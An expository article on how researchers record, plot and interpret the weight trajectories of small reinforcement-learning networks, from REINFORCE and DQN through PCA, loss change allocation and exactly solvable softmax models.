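# Interpreting small reinforcement-learning networks through weight trajectories during training

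## Reinforcement learning in small networks and what a weight trajectory is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and the agent learns through thousands of small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The weight trajectory is the full record of the weights after each change, from the network's random start to its final state. Some researchers try to work out from it what the agent has learned. Small networks suit this work because storing every version takes little space, and because in the simplest environments researchers can calculate exactly how good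 each version was.

### A mouse looking for cheese

The environment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. It is a 13 by 13 grid whose outer ring is wall, leaving 121 open cells. One open cell holds a mouse and another holds a piece of cheese. At every step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, but a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt. All other steps earn nothing, and an episode that runs too long ends without a reward.

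The mouse's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The network computes this policy. It takes in the grid, with the positions of the walls, mouse and cheese marked, and outputs four probabilities, one for each action. There are 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the whole policy can be written as a table with 14,520 rows.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on step *T* gets a return of γ to the power *T* − 1. With γ = 0.9, a five-step route has a return of 0.656 and a nine-step route 0.430. With γ = 1, a detour would not reduce the return, provided the mouse still reached the cheese in time.

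Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the current policy, so a perfect policy has zero regret. Suppose the mouse always starts five steps away, and takes the direct route half the time and a nine-step route the other half. The best achievable expected return is 0.656 and the mouse's is 0.543, so the regret is 0.113. Because the grid has so few arrangements, Elliott and colleagues can calculate the regret of any version of their network exactly. In bigger environments, researchers have to estimate returns from sampled episodes, and they often don't know the best achievable return.

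### How the weights change

The simplest way to train such a network goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who gave a family of learning rules the name REINFORCE. Elliott and colleagues train their mouse with this version of it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{i,t} \, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

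Here *w* is the list of all the weights, and π_w(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network with those weights gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The agent plays a batch of *B* episodes with its current policy. For each step *t* of each episode *i*, the gradient term is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the probability of the action the agent took in that situation. For a softmax output, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, this term has a simple form that solvable models use. The rule multiplies that direction by *R*, the discounted return from that step onward, averages the results over the batch, and moves the weights slightly in the averaged direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate α.

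The rule strongly raises the probability of an action that led quickly to the cheese, weakly raises the probability of one that led there slowly, and changes nothing after an episode without cheese. Since no reward on this grid is negative, the rule never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. Bad actions become rarer only because the probabilities must sum to one and those of better actions grow.

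Williams proved that the average update of a REINFORCE rule points in a direction that increases expected reward. If all weights share one learning rate, that direction is exactly the policy gradient, along which expected reward increases fastest. A single update can point in a very different direction, because it depends on which episodes the agent happened to play. According to course slides from UT Austin, REINFORCE with suitable learning rates converges to a local optimum in theory, but its variance can be high and its learning slow.

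Williams's original rule already includes one remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from the reward. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action just taken, the average direction of the updates stays the same, and a good baseline reduces their scatter. The natural choice is a prediction of the return from the present situation, which for a competent mouse is high next to the cheese and lower farther away. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to make that prediction, while the first network, the actor, chooses the actions. The update then uses the advantage, which is the return minus the critic's prediction, in place of the return itself. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

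Most of the agents in this literature learn by one of four other algorithms. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), weights actions by their estimated advantage and makes several passes over each batch, where REINFORCE makes one. It clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, to remove the incentive for large policy changes. SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), learns from stored experience of earlier policies and trains the actor to maximize both reward and the randomness of its actions. In TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), the actor outputs one definite action and is trained to maximize the critic's estimate of that action's value. TD3 trains two critics toward the lower of their estimates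 and updates the actor once for every two critic updates. DQN, from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), has no actor. It trains a network on randomly drawn past experience to predict the return of each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction.

### The trajectory as a path

A network with 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs would fit CartPole, a standard beginner's task in which the agent receives four numbers describing a cart and the pole balanced on it, and pushes the cart left or right. This network has 114 parameters. Each hidden unit has 4 incoming weights and a bias (a constant added to its input), for a total of 16 × 5 = 80 parameters. Each output has 16 incoming weights and a bias, for another 2 × 17 = 34.

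Those 114 numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of one point in a space with 114 axes, one per parameter. Each update moves the point, and the weight trajectory is the path it takes through the sequence *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, from the random starting weights to the weights after the last update. A run of 1,000 updates gives 1,001 points, or 114,114 numbers, which fit in half a megabyte. *The Ladder in Chaos* (2023), one of the earlier studies of how the parameters of practical policy networks evolve, calls much the same thing a "policy learning path". In longer runs, researchers usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, only every so many updates, so the points between checkpoints are lost.

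An actor-critic agent has more than one weight trajectory, since the actor and the critic each have their own weights. Weight spaces also get large quickly. The policy network that Schulman and colleagues used on simulated robots has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between them. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a baseline agent with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, which gives 120,000 weights between those layers, and the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues has roughly 680,000 parameters in total. Nobody can look at a trajectory in so many dimensions directly, so every picture of one is a projection onto a few dimensions, and the choice of projection affects what the picture shows.

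Distance in this space is also an unreliable guide to difference in behaviour. Swapping two hidden units of the 114-parameter network, together with all their connections, moves the point but leaves the policy unchanged. There are about 21 trillion equivalent orderings of the 16 hidden units. Conversely, when two actions have nearly equal scores, a tiny move can change which one scores higher.

### Why these paths are harder to read than those of supervised learning

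In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The examples and labels stay the same throughout training, so the network's error is a fixed function of its weights, and the weight trajectory is a somewhat noisy path toward lower error.

An agent, by contrast, produces its own training data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the agent rates moving left as the best action, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the data. If it then rates moving right as best, samples from the right will dominate instead. They warn that this feedback can trap the parameters in a poor solution or make them diverge. DQN stores old experience partly to reduce this feedback.

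If, as Williams assumes, the environment's own randomness does not change over time, expected reward is still a fixed function of the weights. But the agent gathers evidence from different parts of the environment as training proceeds. A mouse that has started heading up and left soon stops visiting the cells below and to the right of its start, so its updates carry little information about what to do there. A bend in the trajectory may therefore come from a change in what the agent encountered.

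Data that changes during training can harm a network's learning even without reinforcement learning. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Shallow and deep networks both learned well with fixed data. When the learning problem changed during training, shallow networks only partly recovered, and deeper ones collapsed as their gradients shrank.

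Another difficulty is that the gradient estimates used in training are noisy. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents with PPO or the related method TRPO and stopped them at several points. At each point, they approximated the true gradient from ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from smaller samples. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Standard implementations use around 2,000 pairs per update. At that sample size, the estimates agreed poorly with the true gradient, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement got worse as training went on, and it was worse on Humanoid, a hard simulated walking task, than on easier tasks.

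Part of the problem is that the 2,000 steps are not independent observations. Successive states in an episode are similar, and their gradient vectors are nearly parallel, according to *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026). Ilyas and colleagues note that each update also includes far fewer complete episodes than steps, and that the number of complete episodes falls during training.

The agents still improved, presumably because a small useful component adds up over thousands of updates while the errors partly cancel, though Ilyas and colleagues say they do not have an exact explanation. More accurate gradient estimates also do not guarantee better learning. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) repeats the ten-million-sample comparison for PPO, and on Reacher, a simulated arm, the configurations that performed better had worse gradient estimates.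 In the same measurements, the actor's gradients were much less accurate than the critic's, which suggests that an actor's path is noisier than that of the critic trained with it.

A single step in a weight trajectory therefore means very little, but a long stretch may still mean something. *Connect the Dots* (2026) includes a simplified learning problem for which the expected REINFORCE path is known in advance. Over 800,000 updates with batches of 128, the sampled path followed the expected one and jittered around it. That is encouraging, although noise is least likely to mislead in a problem simple enough to have a known expected path.

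The critic brings a complication of its own, because its targets move. DQN trains its network toward

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

where *r* is the reward just received and *Q* is the return that the network predicts for action *a′* in the next situation *s′*. The target thus contains one of the network's own predictions, whereas a "cat" label, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks, does not change when the model does. To keep the target still for a while, later versions of DQN compute it with θ⁻, a frozen copy of the weights that they refresh at intervals, a device that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts among the two innovations that stabilised the method. Critics that learn from observed returns alone do not escape the problem, since the value of a situation depends on what the agent will do afterwards, and this changes as the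 actor learns.

Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the interaction between actor and critic on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When they held the policy fixed, the critic's estimates converged similarly whether the target copy followed the critic slowly or instantly. When the policy was learning from those estimates, a fast-moving copy made them diverge wildly. On a simulated walking task, Ilyas and colleagues found critics that fitted their training targets well but missed the true value by about 50%.

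Refreshing the frozen target network can leave visible marks in a record of training. *Ouput and Parameter Norm*, a documentation page for the monitoring tool Monitorch, plots the overall size of a small DQN's outputs and parameters as it learns CartPole over 300 episodes. The curves have a jagged corner at every fifth episode, exactly when the program refreshes the target network. Someone who saw only the curves might think the network had learned something new at each corner. The regular spacing points to the refresh schedule, but an algorithm with a less regular schedule would leave marks that are harder to recognise.

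### Two guiding questions

What does the path show about the strategy the agent has learned? And what does it add to simply watching the agent behave?

The second question is demanding because a history of behaviour is easy to record and often informative. *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a post from a training programme for AI alignment researchers, draws the policy of a maze-solving mouse as a field of arrows and follows the arrows through training. The network learned to avoid different walls at different times. The post concludes that the mouse cannot be seeing only its immediate surroundings, presumably because walls that look alike from close up would then have become obstacles together. It reaches this conclusion about the inside of the network without examining any weights. A weight trajectory has to supply something that such a record of the policy leaves out. One candidate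 comes from the cheese grid, where Elliott and colleagues found that the network's weights were still changing after the mouse's behaviour had almost stopped changing.

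## Recording and plotting parameter updates

A researcher needs to record both weights and behaviour during the same run to find out whether the weights reveal anything that behaviour does not. Training programs usually discard nearly all the intermediate weights, so the researcher has to set up the recording before training starts.

### What to save

The main thing to record is a full copy of the weights at each checkpoint, labelled with the number of updates, episodes and environment steps so far. The labels let a researcher match a bend in the trajectory to a scheduled event, such as a refresh of DQN's target network. An actor-critic agent needs one set of copies for the actor's weights and another for the critic's.

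Whether to save gradients as well as weights depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. With plain REINFORCE, the difference between two successive copies of the weights, divided by the learning rate, is the gradient estimate. Adam, a common alternative, computes each weight's step from running averages of its past gradients and their squares, so a weight can move against its current gradient. The weights alone therefore no longer show what the latest batch of episodes contributed.

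These running averages are the optimiser state, and without them a researcher cannot resume training from a checkpoint as if it had never stopped. Checkpoints in *rlens*, a small reinforcement learning library by can2erol, contain the weights, the optimiser's momentum, any target networks, the counters and the state of the random number generator. The random seed takes the least space to store, and if the software gives identical results on identical runs, the researcher can use it to repeat the run and save more copies around a moment that turned out to be interesting.

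Returns should come from separate test episodes as well as from training. Training returns are affected by the agent's exploratory actions, and programs often smooth them, which makes it harder to tell when a sudden improvement happened.

The last item is the policy, recorded as action probabilities on a fixed set of test situations. The set has to stay fixed so that changes in the policy are not confused with changes in what the agent encounters. On the cheese grid, Elliott and colleagues can use all 14,520 situations, and they measure the distance between the mouse's full table of probabilities and tables that represent particular strategies. In a larger environment, a few hundred situations may have to be enough, preferably including some that the trained agent avoids.

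### How often to save

At 4 bytes per weight, one copy of the 114-parameter CartPole network takes 456 bytes. Saving a copy after each of 10,000 updates takes about 4.6 MB, so there is no reason to skip any. A network with a million weights takes 4 MB per copy and 40 GB for the same number of updates, or 160 GB if the researcher also saves the gradient and Adam's two averages for every weight. Recording behaviour as four probabilities for each of the 14,520 mouse situations adds about 232 kB per checkpoint.

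Plotting the weights during training, instead of saving them, avoids the storage problem. *In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) does this by connecting the training program directly to ParaView, a program for displaying large scientific simulations. The other option is to save fewer copies of the weights, but then the spacing between copies matters.

Copies of the weights saved at even intervals tend to miss early changes. When Chen and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 44,000 steps, the plotted paths were fairly straight for roughly the first 100 to 200 steps and wandered afterwards. Saving every 1,000 steps would put that whole straight section between the first two points. Logarithmic spacing captures more of the early changes. For example, saving at the start, after updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192, and after update 10,000 gives 16 copies, nine of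 them by update 128. For a network with a million weights, all 16 copies take up only 64 MB.

Logarithmic spacing leaves long gaps late in the run. No copy is saved between updates 4,096 and 8,192, and an agent can change its strategy abruptly at any point in between. A sensible compromise is to add a copy every 100 updates, which brings the total to a little under 500 MB. Elliott and colleagues spaced checkpoints logarithmically within each of three stages of training, and estimated the network's complexity at six checkpoints per stage.

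Checkpoint spacing also changes the measurements. Suppose a weight takes the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 at successive updates. It travels 0.5 in total and ends 0.3 from where it started, so its detour ratio, as *The Ladder in Chaos* defines it, is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Saving only the first and last values would give a ratio of 1, the value for a direct path. Detour ratios from runs with different checkpoint spacing are therefore not comparable.

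### What current tools log by default

Training libraries record very little about parameter updates automatically. *Logger*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, lists what the library logs. For PPO, the list includes the average return over the last 100 episodes, the losses, the estimated change in the policy at each update, the fraction of samples that PPO clipped, and the randomness of the policy. It has no weights or gradients. RLinf's *Training Metrics* describes a similar set for another training library, plus the overall size of the gradient.

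Experiment trackers can record more, but their defaults are sparse. According to a Weights & Biases guide, *How do I log gradients and model weights with wandb watch*, the company's tracker logs histograms of gradients every 1,000 batches by default and includes weights only if the user asks for them. Sam, who started the forum thread *Wandb.watch doesnt log anything for me*, found that the first record appears after 1,000 steps, not after the first step. A 10,000-update run with one batch per update would therefore produce about ten sets of gradient histograms, with none from early learning. Logging at every step is possible but can slow training considerably.

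The rlens dashboard also shows gradient sizes, action distributions and the spread of weights in each layer. But by default it keeps only the three newest checkpoints, which is enough to resume a run but not to reconstruct the weights' path through training.

Some tools record behaviour in detail but don't record weights. *ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) logs every state, action and reward, and draws each episode as a small squiggle. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, the squiggles and videos showed that agents learned a double swing earlier in training than a single swing. Plots of weights should be judged against how much these behavioural records reveal.

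### Lines and heatmaps of individual weights

The simplest plot has one line per weight, with the number of updates on the horizontal axis. Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Introspection*, examined how weights changed during the training of image classifiers. Most weights barely changed. Of the few that changed a lot, most kept rising or kept falling. A small separate network could learn to predict a weight's value at step 2*t* from its values at steps 0, 0.4*t*, 0.7*t* and *t*.

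When Sinha and colleagues moved all the weights of a network to their predicted values, accuracy sometimes dropped at first and recovered after a few ordinary training steps. They attributed the drop to predicting each weight separately, without regard to the relationships between weights. A line plot has the same limitation, because it shows when each weight moved but not which combinations of movements mattered. It also becomes unreadable beyond perhaps a hundred lines.

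Chen and colleagues tried to show weights moving together by plotting three arbitrarily chosen weights as a path in three dimensions. One path had a series of steps, which they interpreted as the network moving from the neighbourhood of one local minimum to that of another. The plot cannot support that interpretation because it doesn't show the loss or any of the other weights.

A heatmap can show many weights at once, with one coloured cell per weight. *WeightScope* (Gerg, 2026) can fit 20 million weights in one live image. It arranges the cells along a Hilbert curve, a winding line that fills a square while keeping nearby points on the line close together. The user can colour the cells by the weight's value, its latest change or its gradient. To test whether a busy region matters, the user can freeze it or set it to zero during training and see how the loss changes. The visible patches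 should be interpreted with some caution because the order of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary, and a different order would produce different patches.

The heatmaps in rlens show how many weights in a layer have each value at each point in training, so they don't identify individual weights. If two weights swapped values, the heatmap would not change.

### Norms and relative change

For a quick overview, a researcher can reduce each layer to one number per checkpoint. The usual choice is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which Monitorch can plot for each layer once per episode. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2021), in *WeightScale*, used the relative change between checkpoints instead:

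$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\sum_i |w_{t,i} - w_{t-1,i}|}{\sum_i |w_{t-1,i}|}$$

If a layer's weights go from (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), the absolute changes sum to 0.2 and the absolute starting weights sum to 1.0, so the relative change is 20%. A layer's norm may not change when its weights do. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have a Euclidean norm of 1.

Norms can still reveal progress before performance improves. In *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Gabella (2019) trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, starting from weights close to zero. For the first 27 passes through the data, accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing while the norms in the second hidden layer rose steadily. Accuracy then jumped to about 40%.

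Agrawal and colleagues interpret a long stretch of small relative changes as a sign that a layer is approaching its best setting. This interpretation can be badly wrong in reinforcement learning. If a mouse trained with plain REINFORCE never finds the cheese, the relative change is zero even though the agent has learned nothing.

### The direction of successive updates

Cosine similarity between one update and the next shows whether the path keeps its direction or reverses. In a large network, two unrelated updates have a similarity very close to 0.

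Learning can continue while updates reverse direction. Take a single weight *w* with loss *hw*²/2, where *h* is the curvature. With learning rate *α*, each gradient step multiplies the weight by 1 − *αh*. If *αh* is 1.5, the weight goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25, so each update reverses the last, but the loss still falls by three quarters each time. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, found something similar in a large image classifier. Soon after training began, the angle between the net movements over consecutive passes through the data exceeded 90 degrees. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, made the angle larger, although one might expect it to keep the path straight.

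Singh and colleagues also compared the weights at every checkpoint with those at every other, in a grid they call a trajectory map. The map showed three distinct blocks, with boundaries exactly where the training schedule cut the learning rate. Without the schedule, a reader could have mistaken the blocks for stages of learning. The average similarity in the map was 0.764, but two random starts of the same network already had a similarity of 0.374. Many of the network's parameters start at exactly 1, so even unrelated copies point partly in the same direction. Measuring each checkpoint's direction from the starting weights rather than from zero removes that shared component.

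For a policy network, single updates are too noisy to compare, and net movements over a few hundred updates are a better choice.

### PCA and singular value decomposition

Plotting the whole path in two dimensions requires two directions to project it onto. Random directions work badly. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) notes that they capture hardly any of the variation and make the path look like a random walk. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions from the path itself. It finds the direction along which the checkpoints vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

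A network with two weights, measured in hundredths, might have four checkpoints at (10, 0), (10, 4), (12, 6) and (16, 6). Their mean is (12, 4). Subtracting the mean from each checkpoint leaves (−2, −4), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2). The squares of these eight numbers add up to 48, which is the total variation.

The points' positions along the direction (0.71, 0.71), in which both weights rise equally, are −4.24, −1.41, 1.41 and 4.24. Their squares add up to 40. No other direction gives a larger sum, so this is the first principal direction, and it accounts for 40/48, or 83%, of the variation. The remaining 8 is along the direction (0.71, −0.71), where the positions are 1.41, −1.41, −1.41 and 1.41. The two sets of positions form a shallow U when plotted against each other.

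Singular value decomposition (SVD) does this calculation for a matrix *X* of any size, with one row per checkpoint and one column per weight:

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The rows of *V*ᵀ are the directions in weight space. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each direction. The columns of *U* show how the position along each direction changes over training, scaled to length 1. In the example, the singular values are the square roots of 40 and 8, or 6.32 and 2.83, and multiplying each column of *U* by its singular value gives the positions above. PCA is thus an SVD of the checkpoints after subtracting their mean.

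The subtraction matters a great deal. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) subtracts the final weights from every checkpoint before applying PCA. Standard PCA software then subtracts the mean as well, which cancels the effect of that choice, but a plain SVD does not. The temporal SVD in *The Ladder in Chaos* subtracts nothing. For the four checkpoints above, a plain SVD gives these results:

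| Subtracted from each checkpoint | First direction | Share of the squared total |
|---|---|---|
| The mean | (0.71, 0.71) | 83% |
| The final weights | (0.85, 0.53) | 92% |
| Nothing | (0.94, 0.33) | 98% |

With nothing subtracted, the first direction points almost exactly from zero to the average position (12, 4), so the 98% mostly reflects where the network was rather than how it moved. *The Ladder in Chaos* also computes its shares from the singular values rather than their squares, and that method would give 87% here instead of 98%. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if they were computed the same way.

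PCA is practical even for large networks. With 101 checkpoints of a million weights each, the researcher can compute the dot product of every pair of checkpoints and work with a 101 by 101 table. Checkpoint spacing affects the result because PCA counts every checkpoint equally. With logarithmic spacing, the first few hundred updates can affect the result as much as thousands of later ones.

A two-dimensional plot of a training path can look more informative than it is. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* reports that two directions captured over 90% of the variation in two small classifiers. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions also has most of its variation in the first few directions, where it traces smooth curves.

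Drawing the path over contours of the loss or return can also mislead, because the contours describe networks that lie exactly on the plane, while the real checkpoints lie off it. In *Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the loss was constant by design along the paths, but the contours on the PCA plane did not match that constant loss. Likewise, a policy plotted on the 0.5 contour may have quite a different return.

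### Graphs of hidden units and comparisons between runs

PCA usually treats the whole network as one moving point. Gabella instead followed each hidden or output unit separately, using its incoming weights as coordinates. In the CartPole network, each of the 16 hidden units would trace a path through a four-dimensional space. An advantage is that relabelling the hidden units does not change the set of paths.

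Gabella drew the paths with an algorithm called Mapper. It assigns a number to every point, such as its distance from zero, and divides the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals. Within each interval, it groups nearby points into clusters. Each cluster becomes a dot in the graph, and a line joins two dots if their clusters share points.

In a digit classifier with one hidden layer and all weights starting at zero, the plotted trajectories formed a tree. The ten output units first moved together and then split, until each digit had its own branch. Accuracy rose steeply at the first split. For a while, the network mostly mistook nines for sevens, and this error faded around when the branches for 7 and 9 separated. The 100 hidden units ended up on only 12 branches, so many still did much the same thing. The plot links weights to behaviour more closely than most do, but the tree depended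 on the unusual choice to start all weights at zero. With ordinary random weights, the units would already be apart at the first checkpoint and would not share a trunk.

The graph also depends on which quantity Mapper uses to group points before clustering them. For another of Gabella's networks, whose points lay along a smooth surface, using distance from the origin produced a tree, while using coordinates along the first three PCA directions produced a dense grid.

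Comparing whole runs is harder. HSG-AIML's *An Investigation of the Weight Space of Neural Networks* trained copies of one network from different random seeds and clustered all the checkpoints. Checkpoints from different runs were always much farther apart than checkpoints from the same run, so two agents with the same strategy could look unrelated on a shared plot of weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) avoids this problem by plotting networks according to their predictions. For agents, action probabilities on a fixed set of test situations could be used in place of predictions.

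### Loss change allocation

None of these plots shows whether a movement helped. Loss change allocation, from Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divides each change in the loss among the weights. The credit of weight *i* at update *t* is its gradient times its step:

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L(w_t)}{\partial w_i}\,\bigl(w_{t+1,i} - w_{t,i}\bigr)$$

Suppose two weights have gradients of −2 and 0.5, and move by 0.01 and 0.02. Their credits are −0.02 and +0.01, so the first weight's movement lowered the loss, the second's raised it, and the loss fell by about 0.01 overall. A weight that moves where the loss is flat gets no credit.

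The sum is only approximate, because the gradient changes during the step. In Lan and colleagues' image classifiers, it overstated the total fall in loss by 75% to 4,250%. They kept the error in the total below 0.3% by averaging the gradients at the beginning, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and subdividing the step further where necessary. The gradient also has to come from the whole training set, not just the batch used for the update. On one graphics processor, this took 0.4 seconds per update for a network with 84,060 parameters and around 40 seconds for one with 1.4 million.

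On average, only 50% to 58% of the weights with any effect helped at a given update, and individual weights kept switching between helping and hurting. In one network, the first and last layers hurt over the run as a whole. Freezing the last layer at its random initial values improved training, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then helped less. A layer's credit therefore describes its effect along one training path and can't be used to predict what would happen if that layer were frozen.

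Lan and colleagues left tasks beyond supervised learning to future work. Their formula carries over if the expected return *R* replaces *L*, and positive credit then means that a weight's change helped. The gradient is harder to compute because there is no fixed training set. On the cheese grid, a researcher could differentiate the exact formula for the return. Elsewhere, the gradient has to be estimated from many fresh episodes. Reusing the episodes that produced the update would make every weight seem to help. With plain REINFORCE, each step is *α* times the estimated gradient, so each credit would be *α* times that gradient squared, which is never negative.

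The gradient in the middle of a step is awkward too, because the agent never acted with those weights. The researcher can play new episodes with them, or reweight episodes from an earlier policy with the ratio that Elliott and colleagues use in their theory:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{w}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{w_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The environment's probabilities cancel, so the calculation needs only the two policies. But the ratio grows quickly with episode length. If the new weights make each of 20 actions 10% more likely, that episode counts 6.7 times as much, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. A single update is a small step, so its ratios will usually stay closer to 1.

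In reinforcement learning, the training loss is often a poor stand-in for the return. In those cases, dividing the loss among the weights is not informative, though it would be easier because the training program already computes it. For example, Stable-Baselines3 logs a "policy gradient loss" that, according to its documentation, does not have much meaning.

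## Models simple enough to solve on paper

A bend or a flat stretch in a recorded run is hard to interpret without knowing what an ordinary learner would have produced. For a few very simple learners, a formula gives the entire training path. These learners are far from realistic, but they show which features of a learning curve come from the learning rule alone.

### One parameter per action

Consider an agent that is always in the same situation, picks one of a few actions and receives its reward at once. Its policy has one parameter θᵢ for each action, and the softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities:

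$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The expected reward *J* is the sum of each action's probability times its reward. Raising θᵢ slightly raises πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the policy gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

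Each parameter therefore changes in proportion to the probability of its action times the action's advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. With three actions and an average reward of 0.6, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

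The changes still have to be multiplied by the learning rate. Actions 1 and 2 are equally good, but action 1's parameter rises twice as fast because the action is twice as likely.

The three changes always sum to zero because the probability-weighted average of the advantages is zero. The sum of the parameters therefore stays constant throughout training, and the agent's path lies in a plane. Sampled REINFORCE updates also sum to zero. In a PCA of the agent's checkpoints, two directions would explain 100% of the variation, even if the agent had learned nothing useful.

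Part of this also holds in a real network. In the 114-parameter CartPole network, each hidden unit has one outgoing weight per action, and plain REINFORCE changes those two weights by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays constant. The same is true of the two output biases. These 17 constraints confine the path to at most 97 dimensions. Adam rescales each parameter's step separately. It still preserves the constraints when there are two actions, because their gradients have the same size, but not when there are more.

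### Plateaus without a change of strategy

Now take two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and let *p* be the probability of the better one. Its advantage is 1 − *p* and that of the worse action is −*p*, so the parameters change by *p*(1 − *p*) and −*p*(1 − *p*). The difference between them, *d*, fixes the policy, and with small steps it grows at this rate:

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

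One unit of time *t* passes when the learning rates of successive updates add up to 1, which takes 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. The probability changes fastest at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.01 it changes about 640 times more slowly, because the agent rarely tries the action it would learn from.

The equation has the exact solution *t* = *d* + sinh *d* + constant. Going from 1% to 99% takes 108 units of time, but the climb from 10% to 90% takes only 13 of them. The learning curve has a long flat stretch, then a steep rise, then another long flat stretch.

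The agent shifted probability from one action to the other throughout training, though someone who saw only that curve might think the rise marked the discovery of a new strategy. Its weight trajectory is a straight line, with a detour ratio of 1. The weights also keep moving after the curve has levelled off. Between 99% and 99.9%, *d* grows half as much as it did between 50% and 99%.

### An early lead between equally good actions

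In a 2026 post, the AI safety research group Geodesic used the three-action version to study what happens when two actions earn the same reward *r* and the third earns less. Subtracting one update from the other gives the rate at which the gap between the two good actions changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(\theta_1 - \theta_2) = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r - J)$$

As long as the third action has any probability, *r* exceeds the average reward *J*, so the more likely of the two good actions becomes even more likely relative to the other. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect and proves that the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller always increases. The post credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues.

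With the probabilities and rewards in the table above, following the exact gradient brings the expected reward to 99% after about 62 units of time. By then, action 1's lead over action 2 has grown from 2:1 to 8:1, with probabilities of 88% and 11%. Action 1's probability approaches 100% in the limit, but action 2's falls to 1% only after about 9,800 units. For nearly all of that time, the return is almost constant while the agent gradually stops choosing one of its two good actions.

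Whether an early preference grows depends on the learning rule. If each parameter changed by the advantage alone, without the factor of probability, the probabilities of two equally good actions would keep the same ratio throughout training. The natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy, keeps this ratio fixed when each action has its own parameter. A researcher who sees an early preference grow should therefore check the learning rule before looking for a cause in the environment.

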